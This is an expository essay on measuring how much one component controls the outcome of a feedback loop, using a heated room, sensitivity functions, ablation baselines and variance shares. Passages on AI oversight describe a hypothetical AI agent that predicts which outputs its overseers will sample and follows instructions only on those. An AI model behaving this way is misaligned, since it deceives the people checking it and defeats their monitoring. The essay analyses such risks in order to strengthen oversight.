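# Measuring how much one component controls the outcome of a feedback loop

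## Feedback loops and the different things called influence

A feedback loop is a set of connected parts in which each part affects the others and, through them, itself. A thermostat and the room it heats form such a loop, and so do the pancreas and the liver, which together regulate blood sugar. Measuring the influence of one part means working out how much of some outcome, such as the temperature or the sugar level, that part determines. Control engineers, statisticians, philosophers of causation and researchers in AI safety have all built measures of this quantity. They variously call it "control", "influence", "power" or "causal authority", and often use one word for several different things.

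Control is harder to measure in a feedback loop than in a simple chain of causes. Åström and Murray (2008) explain in their engineering textbook *Feedback Systems* that when two systems influence each other, reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular, so the analyst has to treat the system as a whole. They also warn that "control" has many meanings, and define it as "the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems". That definition describes an activity and gives no way to tell how much control a given part has.

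Most of the tools come from two traditions, the older of which is engineering. In 1868, James Clerk Maxwell gave a mathematical analysis of James Watt's governor, a pair of spinning balls that closes a steam valve as the engine speeds up. Harold Black of Bell Telephone Laboratories invented the negative-feedback amplifier in 1927. The other tradition studies causation in general, and includes Herbert Simon's 1953 method for deriving causal direction from a set of equations and Judea Pearl's work from the 1990s onwards. The traditions met late because standard causal models, as Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, do not allow loops.

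### The heated room

Consider a room with a chosen temperature, the set point. Let y be the room's deviation from the set point in degrees. The weather contributes a disturbance d, which is the deviation that would result if the heater stayed at its usual output. The heater contributes a correction u, the warmth it adds above that usual output (or withholds, when u is negative). Then

y = d + u.

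The thermostat sets the heater in proportion to the deviation, and against it:

u = −4y.

The 4 is the loop gain, L: the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation. Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = d − 4y, so 5y = d and

y = 0.2d.

On a night with d = −10, the room therefore settles 2 degrees below the set point, with the heater adding 8 degrees. These illustrative numbers come from the two equations, not from a real building.

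Cold air lowers the room's temperature, a sensor measures the drop, a controller computes a correction, and an actuator (here the heater) delivers it. The added heat changes the sensor's next measurement, and the loop repeats. Engineers call the thing being controlled, here the room, the "plant".

*Feedback control systems*, Boyd's lecture for engineering students, applies the same arithmetic to an electrically heated plate. If the heater's power is fixed in advance, an unexpected 5 watts of heat pushes the plate 5°F off target. If the controller also reacts to the measured error, with a loop gain of 10, the same 5 watts produce an error of 0.45°F. In general, feedback divides the error by 1 + L, which is 11 for the plate and 5 for the room.

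This design always leaves some error. The heater adds extra warmth only when there is a deviation, so if the deviation were exactly zero on a cold night, the heater would stop adding the warmth that kept it there. Weinberger makes a similar point about Watt's governor. The engine's speed falls somewhat as the load rises, according to equations in the same textbooks that routinely describe the governor as holding the speed constant. To remove the remaining error, the controller must also respond to accumulated past error.

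### Unrolling the loop in time

In the two equations, y depends on u and u depends on y, apparently at the same moment. Indexing the variables by time turns this cycle into a chain that runs from earlier values to later ones. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, treats an instantaneous cycle as an artefact of leaving time out of the model, at least for physical systems in which influence takes time to travel.

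*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) describes one natural reading, which treats the equations as update rules that compute each variable's next value from the present values and are applied repeatedly until the values settle. Applied literally to the room, these rules make the temperature swing more widely at each step. The cold lowers it to −10, the heater responds with the full 40 degrees and raises it to +30, and the next correction sends it to −130. The equation y = 0.2d still has its solution at −2, but the process never reaches it. Åström and Murray list such instability as the chief drawback of feedback.

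Real rooms warm gradually. Suppose that in each step the room moves one tenth of the way towards the temperature that the present weather and heater output would eventually produce. This uses the rule by which Weinberger steps a loop through time (the next value equals the present value plus its rate of change multiplied by the length of the step):

next y = y + 0.1 × (d + u − y), with u = −4y at every step.

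Starting at the set point, with d = −10 from then on, the room behaves like this:

| Step | Deviation y | Heater correction u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 6 |
| 3 | −1.75 | 7 |
| 4 | −1.875 | 7.5 |
| Settled | −2 | 8 |

The deviation at step 2 causes the heater's output at step 2, which helps cause the deviation at step 3. No variable at a given step causes itself, and the room still ends at the temperature given by the simple equation.

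The settled equation is still useful for questions about settled states. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2014) sets out conditions under which the resting state of a changing system yields a causal model without time that still correctly predicts the results of outside changes. This model leaves out some detail, since systems with different dynamics can share the same resting model. For example, y = 0.2d is the same whether the room took four steps to settle or four hundred.

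Whether a part has any influence at all can depend on the time scale. Weinberger borrows the example of a bathtub with the tap running. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first, but the water level then falls, which lowers the pressure until the outflow again matches the flow from the tap. The drain therefore has a large effect on the outflow over a minute but none over an hour.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

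A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and of background factors the model leaves unexplained. Each equation runs in one direction, from causes to effect. In the room, the temperature sets the heater's output through u = −4y. The rearranged equation, y = −u/4, fits the records from settled nights equally well, but as a causal equation it would wrongly imply that raising the heater's output cools the room.

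An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. For example, disconnecting the thermostat and holding the heater at its usual output replaces u = −4y with u = 0, so the room's temperature follows the weather, y = d.

The choice of variable needs care because some interventions disable the mechanism under study. Weinberger's example is fixing the speed of the governed engine. Similarly, if an experimenter used a second heater to hold the room exactly at the set point, the thermostat would make no corrections, whatever the weather. It would be wrong to conclude that the thermostat does nothing, because the experiment removed the deviations it responds to.

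A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular run if one thing had been different. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) computes counterfactuals for systems that change over time by recovering the background disturbances from the recorded run, then running the model again with the same disturbances and one thing changed. If the record for one night shows y = −2 and u = 8, the disturbance must have been −10. With the heater held at its usual output, the room would have been 10 degrees too cold that night instead of 2.

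### Four quantities under one name

With these tools it is possible to separate four things that people mean when they say that a part "controls" an outcome.

The realised effect is the difference that the part's actual behaviour made. A heater stuck on full always adds 15 degrees. On the cold night, it raises the room from 10 degrees below the set point to 5 above, so its realised effect is 15 degrees. A working thermostat on the same night has a realised effect of only 8 degrees but leaves the room closer to the set point. The stuck heater also does nothing to offset changes in the weather, so if the night gets 5 degrees colder, the room does too.

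Disturbance removal is the extent to which a part's responses stop disturbances from reaching the outcome. The thermostat removes four fifths of every disturbance its heater can handle, but its realised effect can still be zero. On a mild night with d = 0, it makes no correction and the temperature is what it would have been anyway, though the thermostat would have countered a cold front as much as on any other night. The realised effect can also average to zero across nights, because the corrections of +8 at d = −10 and −8 at d = +10 cancel.

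The maximum effect is the largest change in the outcome that the part could cause with its available actions. Suppose the room has an override switch that bypasses the thermostat and turns the heater to full, but nobody ever presses it. Its realised effect is zero and it removes no disturbances. But on the cold night, when the heater is adding 8 of its possible 15 degrees, pressing the switch would make the room 7 degrees warmer.

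Formal permission to act depends only on the rules. Suppose a building supervisor's contract entitles her to order the heater off at any hour, but she has not done so in ten years. Her realised effect is zero, like the switch's, but her maximum effect is unknown. It depends on whether she can see the temperature and whether her order would reach the heater in time. A tenant who knows where the override switch is has a large maximum effect but no permission. The supervisor may never have acted because the temperature never crossed the limit at which she would have stepped in, or because she would not have stepped in at any temperature. Records of ordinary nights are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

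The same part can also have very different influence on different outcomes, such as the temperature of a room and the cost of heating it. In an essay on the different senses of "control" in a mind or a machine, tsvibt (2022) describes a window air conditioner running while the thermostat is set to 90°F. The air conditioner barely changes the temperature, but it makes the furnace work noticeably harder. In the illustrative room, a unit that removes 5 degrees of warmth changes d from −10 to −15. The temperature falls by 1 degree, while the heater's correction rises from 8 to 12.

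tsvibt adds that control is not conserved, so there is no fixed stock of it to share out. Two people who each throw a rock through the same window at the same moment both cause it to break. In the room, removing the sensor loses the whole 8-degree correction, and so does removing the heater. Adding their separate effects would credit them with 16 degrees when the room gained 8.

### Selection, control and two senses of "optimisation-based"

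In AI safety, the question arose from an attempt to define an optimiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had proposed measuring optimisation power by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argued that this measure covers two different kinds of process. A selection process, such as a search algorithm, tries many candidates, scores each one and outputs the best. Measuring its success is fairly objective, because the candidates and scoring rule are explicit and one can compare the output with a random candidate.

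A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world. The target it hits is small only compared with the paths it did not take, so the measurement depends on a judgement about what else could have happened. It is also not obvious what an unoptimised missile would do or, for many controllers, what target to assign them. Demski did not formally define the distinction between selection and control, and ended the post still somewhat confused about it, suggesting that it may classify kinds of analysis better than kinds of object. A chess program, for example, is a controller in the game it is playing and uses selection to choose each move.

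The post was a reply to an essay on mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system that itself optimises for some objective. The essay defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score well. Its example of something that doesn't qualify was a bottle cap, which keeps water in but runs no search. Demski agreed about bottle caps but objected that the definition also excludes thermostats, plants and much more powerful things of the same type. He suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" on which bottle caps score very low and thermostats score high.

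The result of such a measure depends on what the component is compared with. When someone tips a bottle over, a cap makes a large difference compared with no cap, but none compared with a cap that cannot respond to anything, because an ordinary cap does not respond either. A thermostat makes a difference compared with either no thermostat or one that cannot respond.

Demski cared about this problem because a thermostat-like process inside an AI system might push strongly towards a bad outcome without explicit planning. An inspector who looked only for internal search would miss the process, but a measure of its effect on outcomes might detect it. People who oversee AI systems have a second reason to care, as the building supervisor illustrates. A reviewer can have the right to veto an automated decision, but finding out whether a veto would arrive in time to change anything takes a separate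 investigation. The problem is older than AI, and some aircraft components have had control that no designer intended.

Measures of influence in this field are often called "optimisation-based", a label with two senses. In the first sense, the component does the optimising, and the measure captures how strongly it pushes the outcome towards a target. Demski's "control power" would be a measure of this type. J Bostock's Op, a related measure that has been worked out, compares how sensitive the outcome is to disturbances when a component responds and when it cannot. In the second sense, the analyst does the optimising, by searching the actions open to a component for the one with the largest effect. Performative power, which measures how far a company's algorithm could shift the behaviour of the people it acts on, is of this second type.

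The two senses of influence can rank the same parts in opposite orders. The unused override switch scores zero in the first sense and 7 degrees in the second. With a weaker heater that can add or withhold at most 1 degree, the thermostat still removes four fifths of any disturbance up to 1.25 degrees. On calm days it therefore scores as well in the first sense as it did with the original heater, but it scores at most 1 degree in the second because none of its possible actions can move the room's temperature further.

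## Specifying the component, the outcome and the comparison

Two teams can apply the same measure to the same heater and report different amounts of influence because they drew the component's boundary differently, chose different outcomes or periods, or compared the working heater with different alternatives. A team can't settle these choices by measuring, so it has to make them beforehand and write them down.

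### Where the component ends

"The thermostat" could mean the controller alone, the controller and its sensor, or both of these plus the person who sets the dial. Suppose the sensor reads 1 degree too warm. The controller responds to y + 1 instead of y, and the room settles at y = 0.2d − 0.8, which is 0.8 degrees lower than it would with an accurate sensor. If the component includes the sensor, this difference is the component's own effect. If it doesn't, the sensor's error is another disturbance. The controller passes four fifths of that error on to the room temperature, although it removes four fifths of the effect of any change in the weather.

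A similar problem is whether to count the occupant who sets the dial as part of the component. Turning the dial up by 2 degrees warms the room by 1.6 degrees. If she changes the setting often over a winter, most of the variation in room temperature may come from those changes. A component that includes her is then the main source of variation, while the thermostat alone mostly reduces it.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a general argument of this kind. In some cases, one plausible choice of causal variables produces a model that contains an agent, and another equally plausible choice produces a model without one. The paper concludes that whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on an arbitrary prior commitment. Measuring influence needs less than that, because two teams that agree on a boundary can get the same number without agreeing that it is the true one. (J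 Bostock has proposed searching for an optimiser's boundary instead of stipulating it.)

The size of the parts can reverse a finding, such as whether language models have parts dedicated to particular tasks, which one study's results support for single neurons but not for larger parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) looked for the circuit (the set of internal parts that matter for a task) behind each of six tasks in five language models. It then measured how much accuracy fell when each circuit was disabled. When the parts were large (between 234 and 1,188 per model), disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different method of finding circuits. When the parts were single neurons (at least 229,376 per model), the difference was far larger. But the neuron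 circuits were much less consistent across examples of the same task. The neurons common to most examples typically made up about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 78% to 89% for the large parts.

### Listing the controllers and feedback paths

An analyst has to notice a part before she can decide whether to include it in the system. One step of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in complex systems, helps with this. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and advises her to include the parts over which the designers have some control. The designers of a nuclear power plant, for example, have some control over the release of radioactive material but not over the direction of the wind.

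She then draws a control structure. The diagram contains controllers, the processes they control, the control actions that pass down to those processes, the feedback that comes back up, and any other inputs and outputs. Higher positions stand for greater authority. She can start coarsely, for example by treating two or three pilots as one flight crew, and add actuators and sensors later. To measure influence she has to add them before fixing the boundary, for the reason the faulty sensor illustrates. For the heated room, the structure contains at least these paths:

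| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant | Turns the dial | Thermostat | Feels the temperature |
| Thermostat | Raises or lowers the output | Heater | Sensor reading |
| Anyone at the override switch | Turns the output to full | Heater | Feels the temperature |
| Building supervisor | Orders the heater off | Heater | Unknown |

Three controllers can send the heater conflicting commands, and the supervisor may have no reading on which to base hers. Leveson and Thomas say that simply drawing the structure sometimes exposes such flaws. They also give an example of a missing path. The brake pedals in a university's flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. An investigator who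 looked only at the pilots and the pedals might have blamed one or the other.

A command arrow in the diagram shows that someone can send a command, but not that anyone will obey it or that obeying would change the outcome much. STPA also reserves the word "control" for purposeful decisions backed by authority, so a pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond but does not control it in this sense. A measure of influence counts any effect on the outcome, whatever its purpose, which means the feedback arrows need checking as well as the command arrows.

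Two groups have applied STPA to loss of control over AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that an AI system can be the controller or part of the controlled process. They analyzed only the simplest arrangement, in which a human controls a process that contains an AI, and left out systems with several AI agents or controllers that combine a human and an AI. In their example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag chats that suggest a bomb threat, and staff check a sample of its output. In one hypothetical scenario, the agent predicts which outputs the staff will sample and follows instructions only on those. The staff's feedback would then depend on the agent they are checking, so an analyst who modeled the sampling as an independent sensor would overestimate the staff's control.

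Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, drew a structure for an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it. It has three controllers. A safety and security team can shut down the agent or replace its output with a trusted model's. A software engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or shut it down. The third controller is the agent itself, which writes code and runs commands that alter the company's codebase. The structure covers only the company, so it leaves out effects on wider society. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would plausibly draw different structures from the same sources. Drawing the diagram still requires an analyst to make choices, but it lets others inspect them.

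### Which outcome, and over how long

The same study includes a second analysis, using a method that looks for danger in the ordinary variability of work. In this analysis, the company's policies and permissions are background conditions that stay constant during one coding task. They can drift over weeks and months as exceptions accumulate and staff drop alerts that never catch anything. The people who set policy therefore have no measurable effect on the differences between tasks done in one afternoon, but could have a large effect on the differences between tasks done over a year.

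Timing also limits the monitoring team. It reviews the agent's sessions after they end, so the company may have already merged the code by the time a warning arrives. The team then can't influence that change, though it may affect later ones. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed all this from public documents and did not observe any company at work, so their findings identify periods worth measuring but include no measurements.

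In the heated room, the thermostat's realised effect depends on the period it is measured over. If the heater had stayed at its usual output on the cold night described earlier, the room would have been at −1, −1.9, −2.71 and −3.44 degrees after the first four steps. The difference from the temperatures under the working thermostat is the realised effect, which is zero after one step, 0.4 degrees after two, about 1.6 after four and 8 once the room has settled.

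Specifying the outcome also means choosing a statistic. It could be the average temperature, the variation around that average, or the chance of crossing some limit, such as the temperature at which pipes freeze. A component can have a large effect on one of these and none on another.

### What the component is compared with

This example uses a mild season, in which the weather disturbance averages zero and has a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1 degree. The heater's usual output, which the set point relies on, now supplies a constant 3 degrees of warmth, and the thermostat adjusts the output around that level. The table gives the results once the temperature has settled, for the working heater and three baselines. The last column is calculated for normally distributed disturbances.

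| Heater | Mean deviation | Spread | Chance of being over 1 degree too cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding | 0 | 0.2 | About 1 in 3.5 million |
| Fixed at its average | 0 | 1 | 16% |
| Absent | −3 | 1 | 98% |
| Replaying an unrelated run | 0 | 1.28 | 22% |

Fixing the heater at its average output stops it from responding to temperature but keeps the 3 degrees of warmth it adds, while removing it takes away both the response and the warmth. A team that looked only at the mean temperature would conclude that the heater does nothing if they fixed its output, and that it contributes 3 degrees if they removed it.

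In the replay, the heater delivers the corrections it made on other nights. Those corrections have a spread of 0.8 and are unrelated to the current weather, so the variances add to 1² + 0.8² = 1.64, which gives the room's temperature a spread of √1.64 ≈ 1.28. The temperature varies more than it would with a heater that never adjusts, because the replayed heater sometimes adds heat on a warm night.

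If the analyst freezes the heater at its output from the same run and keeps the weather the same, nothing changes, because the heater delivers exactly what it did before. The comparison is informative only when she changes the disturbance. If she makes the night 1 degree colder, the room cools by 1 degree with the heater frozen, instead of by 0.2 degrees with the heater free to respond.

Researchers face the same choice when they ablate, or disable, part of an AI model to study how it works. Some set the part's output to zero, some fix it at its average, and some replace it with the part's output from an unrelated input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that any substitute can do damage in two ways. "Deletion" removes the information that the part supplied about the present input. "Spoofing" supplies false information, so the rest of the model reacts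 as if it had received a different input, or a combination that never occurred in training. In the room, deletion raises the spread from 0.2 to 1, and spoofing with the replayed corrections raises it to 1.28.

Li and Janson isolate the effect of deleting a part by replacing its output with the constant that does the least damage. In the room, that constant is the average. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to complete sentences with the right person's name. For the median part, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the average, 18% as much as an unrelated input and 11% as much as zero. The same part could therefore look several times more important under one baseline than under another, even on the same task.

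*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that setting parts of image-recognition networks to zero did significantly less damage than fixing them at their averages, so zero is not always the harshest substitute. Since nobody can tell in advance which baseline will be harsher, it is worth trying more than one. Li and Subramani first set the disabled parts to zero, then repeated the work with averages, and their conclusions held.

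We also need to specify whether the rest of the system can react. If the occupant plugs in a portable heater with a loop gain of 1 whenever the main one stops responding, the spread rises to 0.5 instead of 1. The main heater then appears less important, although it works exactly as before. Li and Janson hold every other part of the model fixed, which suits a question about how a network computes its output. To predict what would happen if a real heater broke down, we would have to let the occupant react.

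### When the component is a person

Removing a person from a decision process can stop the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use this to separate two causal roles. A human "in the loop" has a constitutive role, because the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. A human "on the loop" has a corrective role, because the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. They compare the first role to a gate, such as a mandatory sign-off, and the second to a switch, such as a limited time in which to veto. An established scale of automation places these two arrangements at adjacent levels, as if they differed only in degree.

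A component's role determines what we can learn from a baseline. Suppose a clerk reviews 1,000 recommendations from an algorithm and stops 3. If every decision needs her signature, removing her leaves no decisions, so she seems to determine all 1,000. She would get the same score if she signed everything unread. If she only has a veto, removing her changes 3 decisions. Replacing her with automatic approval changes 3 decisions in either role, and none if she signs everything unread. Replaying her verdicts in a random order would change about 6, because 3 bad recommendations would go through and 3 good ones would be stopped.

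Automatic approval is therefore usually the more informative baseline for a gate. For a switch, however, it misses the overseer's ability to intervene when she doesn't use it. Baum and Laux note that a watchful overseer who lets a decision stand makes no causal difference to it, even though she would have stopped a defective one. As with the building supervisor, an analyst cannot tell from ordinary records whether she was watching or asleep, and so has to include cases that warrant intervention.

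One person can have several roles, depending on which process the analyst is studying. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so she is a gate for lane changes. The car chooses routes by itself but lets her override them, so she is a switch for routes. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to intervene, though she may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. A single figure for "the driver's influence" would combine her influence over all three processes.

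It can also be hard to separate a person's judgement from the machine's. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has learned to recognise danger the way the system does. Switching the system off for a day would remove its alerts but not its effect on her judgement. Comparing clinicians who use the system with clinicians who never have would include that effect, although the two groups might differ in other ways. The taxonomy makes such questions easier to state but contains no data on how often overseers succeed.

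### A written specification

Leveson and Thomas recommend recording each controller's purpose and responsibilities, and any important assumptions, next to the diagram. A measurement of influence needs the choices above as well, in enough detail for another team to repeat it. An audit would add the limits within which the component has permission to act. For the heated room, a short version could read:

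| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Component | The controller and heater, from the sensor's reading to the delivered warmth; the sensor, dial and occupant are outside |
| Working behaviour | y = d + u, with u = −4y; u = 0 corresponds to 3 degrees of warmth |
| Disturbance | One independent value of d per night, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| Outcome | Mean and standard deviation of the settled deviation y |
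| Period | 10,000 nights, each long enough for the room to settle |
| Baseline | Heater fixed at its average output (u = 0), with the same weather |
| Other parts | Accurate sensor, constant dial setting, no other heating |
| Expected result | Mean close to 0 in both cases; standard deviation about 0.2 with the component responding and 1 at the baseline |

A team that changed only the baseline, by removing the heater, should find a mean of about −3 and a standard deviation of about 1.

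## Sensitivity and shares of variance

Once a team has written down the component, outcome and baseline, the simplest measurement is to change one input slightly and see how far the outcome moves. The local sensitivity is the change in the outcome y per unit change in the input x, when the change is very small and the other inputs stay constant. Formally, it is the partial derivative ∂y/∂x. For example, the heated room's sensitivity to the weather is 0.2.

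### Where a change enters the loop

People can make a change at several places in a feedback loop, and the sensitivity differs between them. Let r be the number of degrees by which the occupant has turned the dial up from its original setting, and measure y from that original setting. Let n be the sensor's error, which is positive when the sensor reads too warm. The thermostat responds to the gap between the target and the reading, so

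u = 4(r − y − n).

Substituting this into y = d + u, as before, gives 5y = d + 4r − 4n, and therefore

y = 0.2d + 0.8r − 0.8n.

With a loop gain of L, the same steps give y = Sd + Tr − Tn, where

S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

Engineers call S the sensitivity function and T the complementary sensitivity function, because S + T = 1. Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, derives the same result for systems with many inputs and outputs. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, describes S as the factor that converts the outcome without feedback into the outcome with it. (J Bostock's Op starts from the same ratio.)

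| Change of 1 degree | Effect at L = 1 | Effect at L = 4 | Effect at L = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer weather | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Heater delivers more than the controller ordered | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Occupant turns the dial up | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Sensor reads too warm | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.99 |

In a tight (high-gain) loop, the controller cancels most of any push at the actuator. A small stove that would warm the room by 1 degree on its own warms it by only 0.2 degrees, because the heater supplies 0.8 degrees less. Cooling the sensor so that it reads 1 degree too cold warms the room by 0.8 degrees. The people who set the target or affect the reading therefore have the most influence. The hypothetical AI agent that follows instructions only on the outputs its overseers will sample has this kind of influence, because it acts on their measurements.

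A thermostat can cancel a change in the heater's output only while the loop is running. Replacing the output disconnects the thermostat, so an analyst who reports "the effect of the heater's output" should say whether she replaced the output or added to it.

The figure for the dial also depends on the design. If the thermostat multiplies the dial's signal by 1.25 before comparing it with the reading, turning the dial by 1 degree warms the room by a full degree, and the other figures stay the same. Åström recommends designing this way, by choosing the response to disturbances first and then adjusting the response to commands. Designers can't adjust the response to sensor error separately, because S + T = 1. A thermostat that cancels 99% of a lasting change in the weather also passes on 99% of a lasting sensor error.

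A high loop gain also makes the heater's strength matter less. If the heater becomes 10% weaker, L falls from 4 to 3.6, and the response to the dial falls by about 2%, from 0.8 to about 0.78. Åström gives the general rule that, for small changes, the relative change in T is S times the relative change in the process under control. He also warns against testing only one entry point. In one of his examples, the response to a new set point looks smooth, but a constant disturbance drives the outcome further and further from its target.

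### How fast the change is

The figures above apply after the room's temperature has settled. In the stepped version of the room, turning the dial up by 1 degree raises the temperature by 0.4 degrees after one step, 0.6 after two, 0.7 after three and eventually 0.8. *Operator theoretic measures of causality from linearised dynamics* (Srivastava, Cattafesta and Dawson, 2025) defines the influence of one variable on another as the derivative of the second variable's later value with respect to the first variable's present value, so the influence has a separate value for each time lag.

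Measuring an effect at only one time lag can be misleading. In one example with three variables, the first variable lowers the third directly but raises it through the second. The first variable's total effect on the third after time t is t²/2 − t, which is negative before t = 2, zero at t = 2, and positive afterwards. An analyst who checked only at t = 2 would find no influence.

Feedback can even amplify fast disturbances. Suppose the weather disturbance switches between +1 and −1 degree at every step. The room temperature swings by 0.053 degrees each way when the heater is held at its usual output, and by 0.067 degrees, or 27% more, when the thermostat responds. The swing grows because the heater's correction for each cold step arrives during the next warm one. This thermostat amplifies any disturbance that repeats in less than about eight steps. Engineers therefore treat S as a function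 of frequency instead of a single number. Åström describes a "water-bed effect", in which reducing S at some frequencies increases it at others.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, measurement noise tends to occur at high frequencies, so designers usually keep the loop gain low there. Slow sensor errors, such as a lasting bias, still pass through almost in full.

### Shares of variance

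A local sensitivity describes what would happen if an input changed, but not how much the input changes in practice. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) contrasts it with global methods, which divide the uncertainty in an outcome among all its inputs. Unlike a local method, a global one generally requires the analyst to specify a probability distribution for the inputs.

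The most widely used global measures are Sobol indices. The first-order index of an input x is the share of the outcome's variance that x explains on its own:

Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y).

Here E[y | x] is the average outcome over all the other inputs for a given value of x. The total index adds every interaction that involves x. It is also the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew every input except x.

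In the room with an accurate sensor, y = 0.2d + 0.8r. If d and r vary independently, each contributes its squared sensitivity times its variance to the variance of y. Because d and r don't interact, each variable's first-order index equals its total index.

| Loop gain | Standard deviation of d | Standard deviation of r | Variance from weather | Variance from dial | Weather's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
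| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.64 | 2.56 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The weather's share falls from 80% in the first row to 20% in the second only because the occupant turns the dial more. The thermostat, heater and weather are the same in both rows. In the third row, the share is back at 80% because the thermostat is weaker. A share of 80% could therefore mean that the occupant rarely touches the dial or that the thermostat is weak. To tell which, we need the sensitivities and the spread of each input as well as the shares.

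The thermostat does not appear in the table because it adds no variation of its own. It therefore has no share of the variance, however much of the weather's effect it cancels, unless the way it works varies. Suppose the occupant switches it off on a random half of nights, leaving the heater at its usual output, and d has mean 0 and variance 1. Then y is d on half of the nights and 0.2d on the others, so the total variance is 0.52. The weather alone explains 69% of this, and the switch alone explains none, because the average temperature is the same whether the thermostat is on or off. The remaining 31% comes from their interaction, since the switch determines how much the weather affects the temperature.

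The total indices are then 100% for the weather and 31% for the switch, which add up to 131%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) explains that total indices count each interaction once for every input involved. Shapley shares avoid this double counting by averaging over the orders in which the components could be added.

Standard Sobol indices also require independent inputs, but in a feedback loop the correction depends on the disturbance. Suppose an analyst treats the weather d and the heater's correction u as the two inputs to y = d + u. With a constant dial and an accurate sensor, u = −0.8d, so knowing either input determines y. Each input then has a first-order index of 100%, and the two add up to 200%. If we define the total index as the share of variance left when all other inputs are known, each input's total index is zero. *On quantile oriented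 sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that with dependent inputs, the first-order effects can add up to more than the total variance, and the total effects to less.

*Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) mentions the simple remedy of grouping inputs that depend on each other and calculating one index for each group. In the room, that would put the weather and the heater in a single group with 100% of the variance, which is correct but doesn't separate their effects. It is usually better to choose inputs from outside the loop, such as the weather and the sensor's error. The dial qualifies only if the occupant doesn't adjust it in response to the temperature, because doing so would make her another controller in the loop.

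The indices can take a lot of computation for complicated models. Francom and Nachtsheim calculated them for a model that predicts the stress in a material from ten uncertain parameters. One parameter alone explained about 70% of the variance, a second explained about 10%, and the interaction between these two explained 6%. They treated the results of one method, which used two million runs of the model, as the truth. They matched these results with 1,000 runs by fitting an emulator, a statistical approximation of the model that takes much less computation to run, and calculating the indices from that.

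### The strength of a causal arrow

Even a correct share of variance doesn't always measure causation. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, accept it as the fraction a cause contributes when the equations are linear and the cause is independent of the outcome's other causes. In other cases it can fail badly. Suppose a light is on exactly when two fair coins show different faces. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict the light, so each coin has a first-order index of zero, yet turning over either coin always switches the light on or off.

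Janzing and colleagues looked for a measure that would work for any relationship between variables. They based it on mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. It is measured in bits, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit. They wanted the strength of an arrow in a causal graph, or of a set of arrows, to meet five conditions:

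- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the data must be consistent with a graph that lacks those arrows.
- If the whole graph is X → Y, the strength of the arrow equals the mutual information between X and Y.
- The strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes.
- The strength of X → Y is at least the information that X gives about Y when Y's other direct causes are already known.
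- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

They do not claim that every reasonable measure has to meet these conditions, but their own does. It treats each arrow as a wire. An experimenter cuts the wire from X to Y and feeds the end at Y random values drawn from X's distribution, independently of everything else. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original system and the cut one. This is the average of log₂(P/P′) over data from the original system, where P is the probability of an observation with the wire intact and P′ is the probability with it cut. If cutting the wire changes nothing, the strength is zero.

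Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from a patient's decision to her infection means giving the same number of doses to people chosen at random. An analyst who knows the equations and their noise terms can simulate the cut by shuffling the recorded values of X among the runs and recalculating Y. For the heater, this is the earlier baseline of replaying corrections from unrelated nights.

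Applying the measure to the stepped room shows why mutual information isn't enough by itself. If the dial is constant, the sensor is accurate and the weather takes a new, independent, normally distributed value at every step, the next temperature is 0.9y + 0.1u + 0.1d, with u = −4y. In a comparison case, the heater responds to the thermostat as before but vents all its warmth outdoors, so the next temperature is 0.9y + 0.1d. The table gives the influence of the heater's output on the next temperature, in bits.

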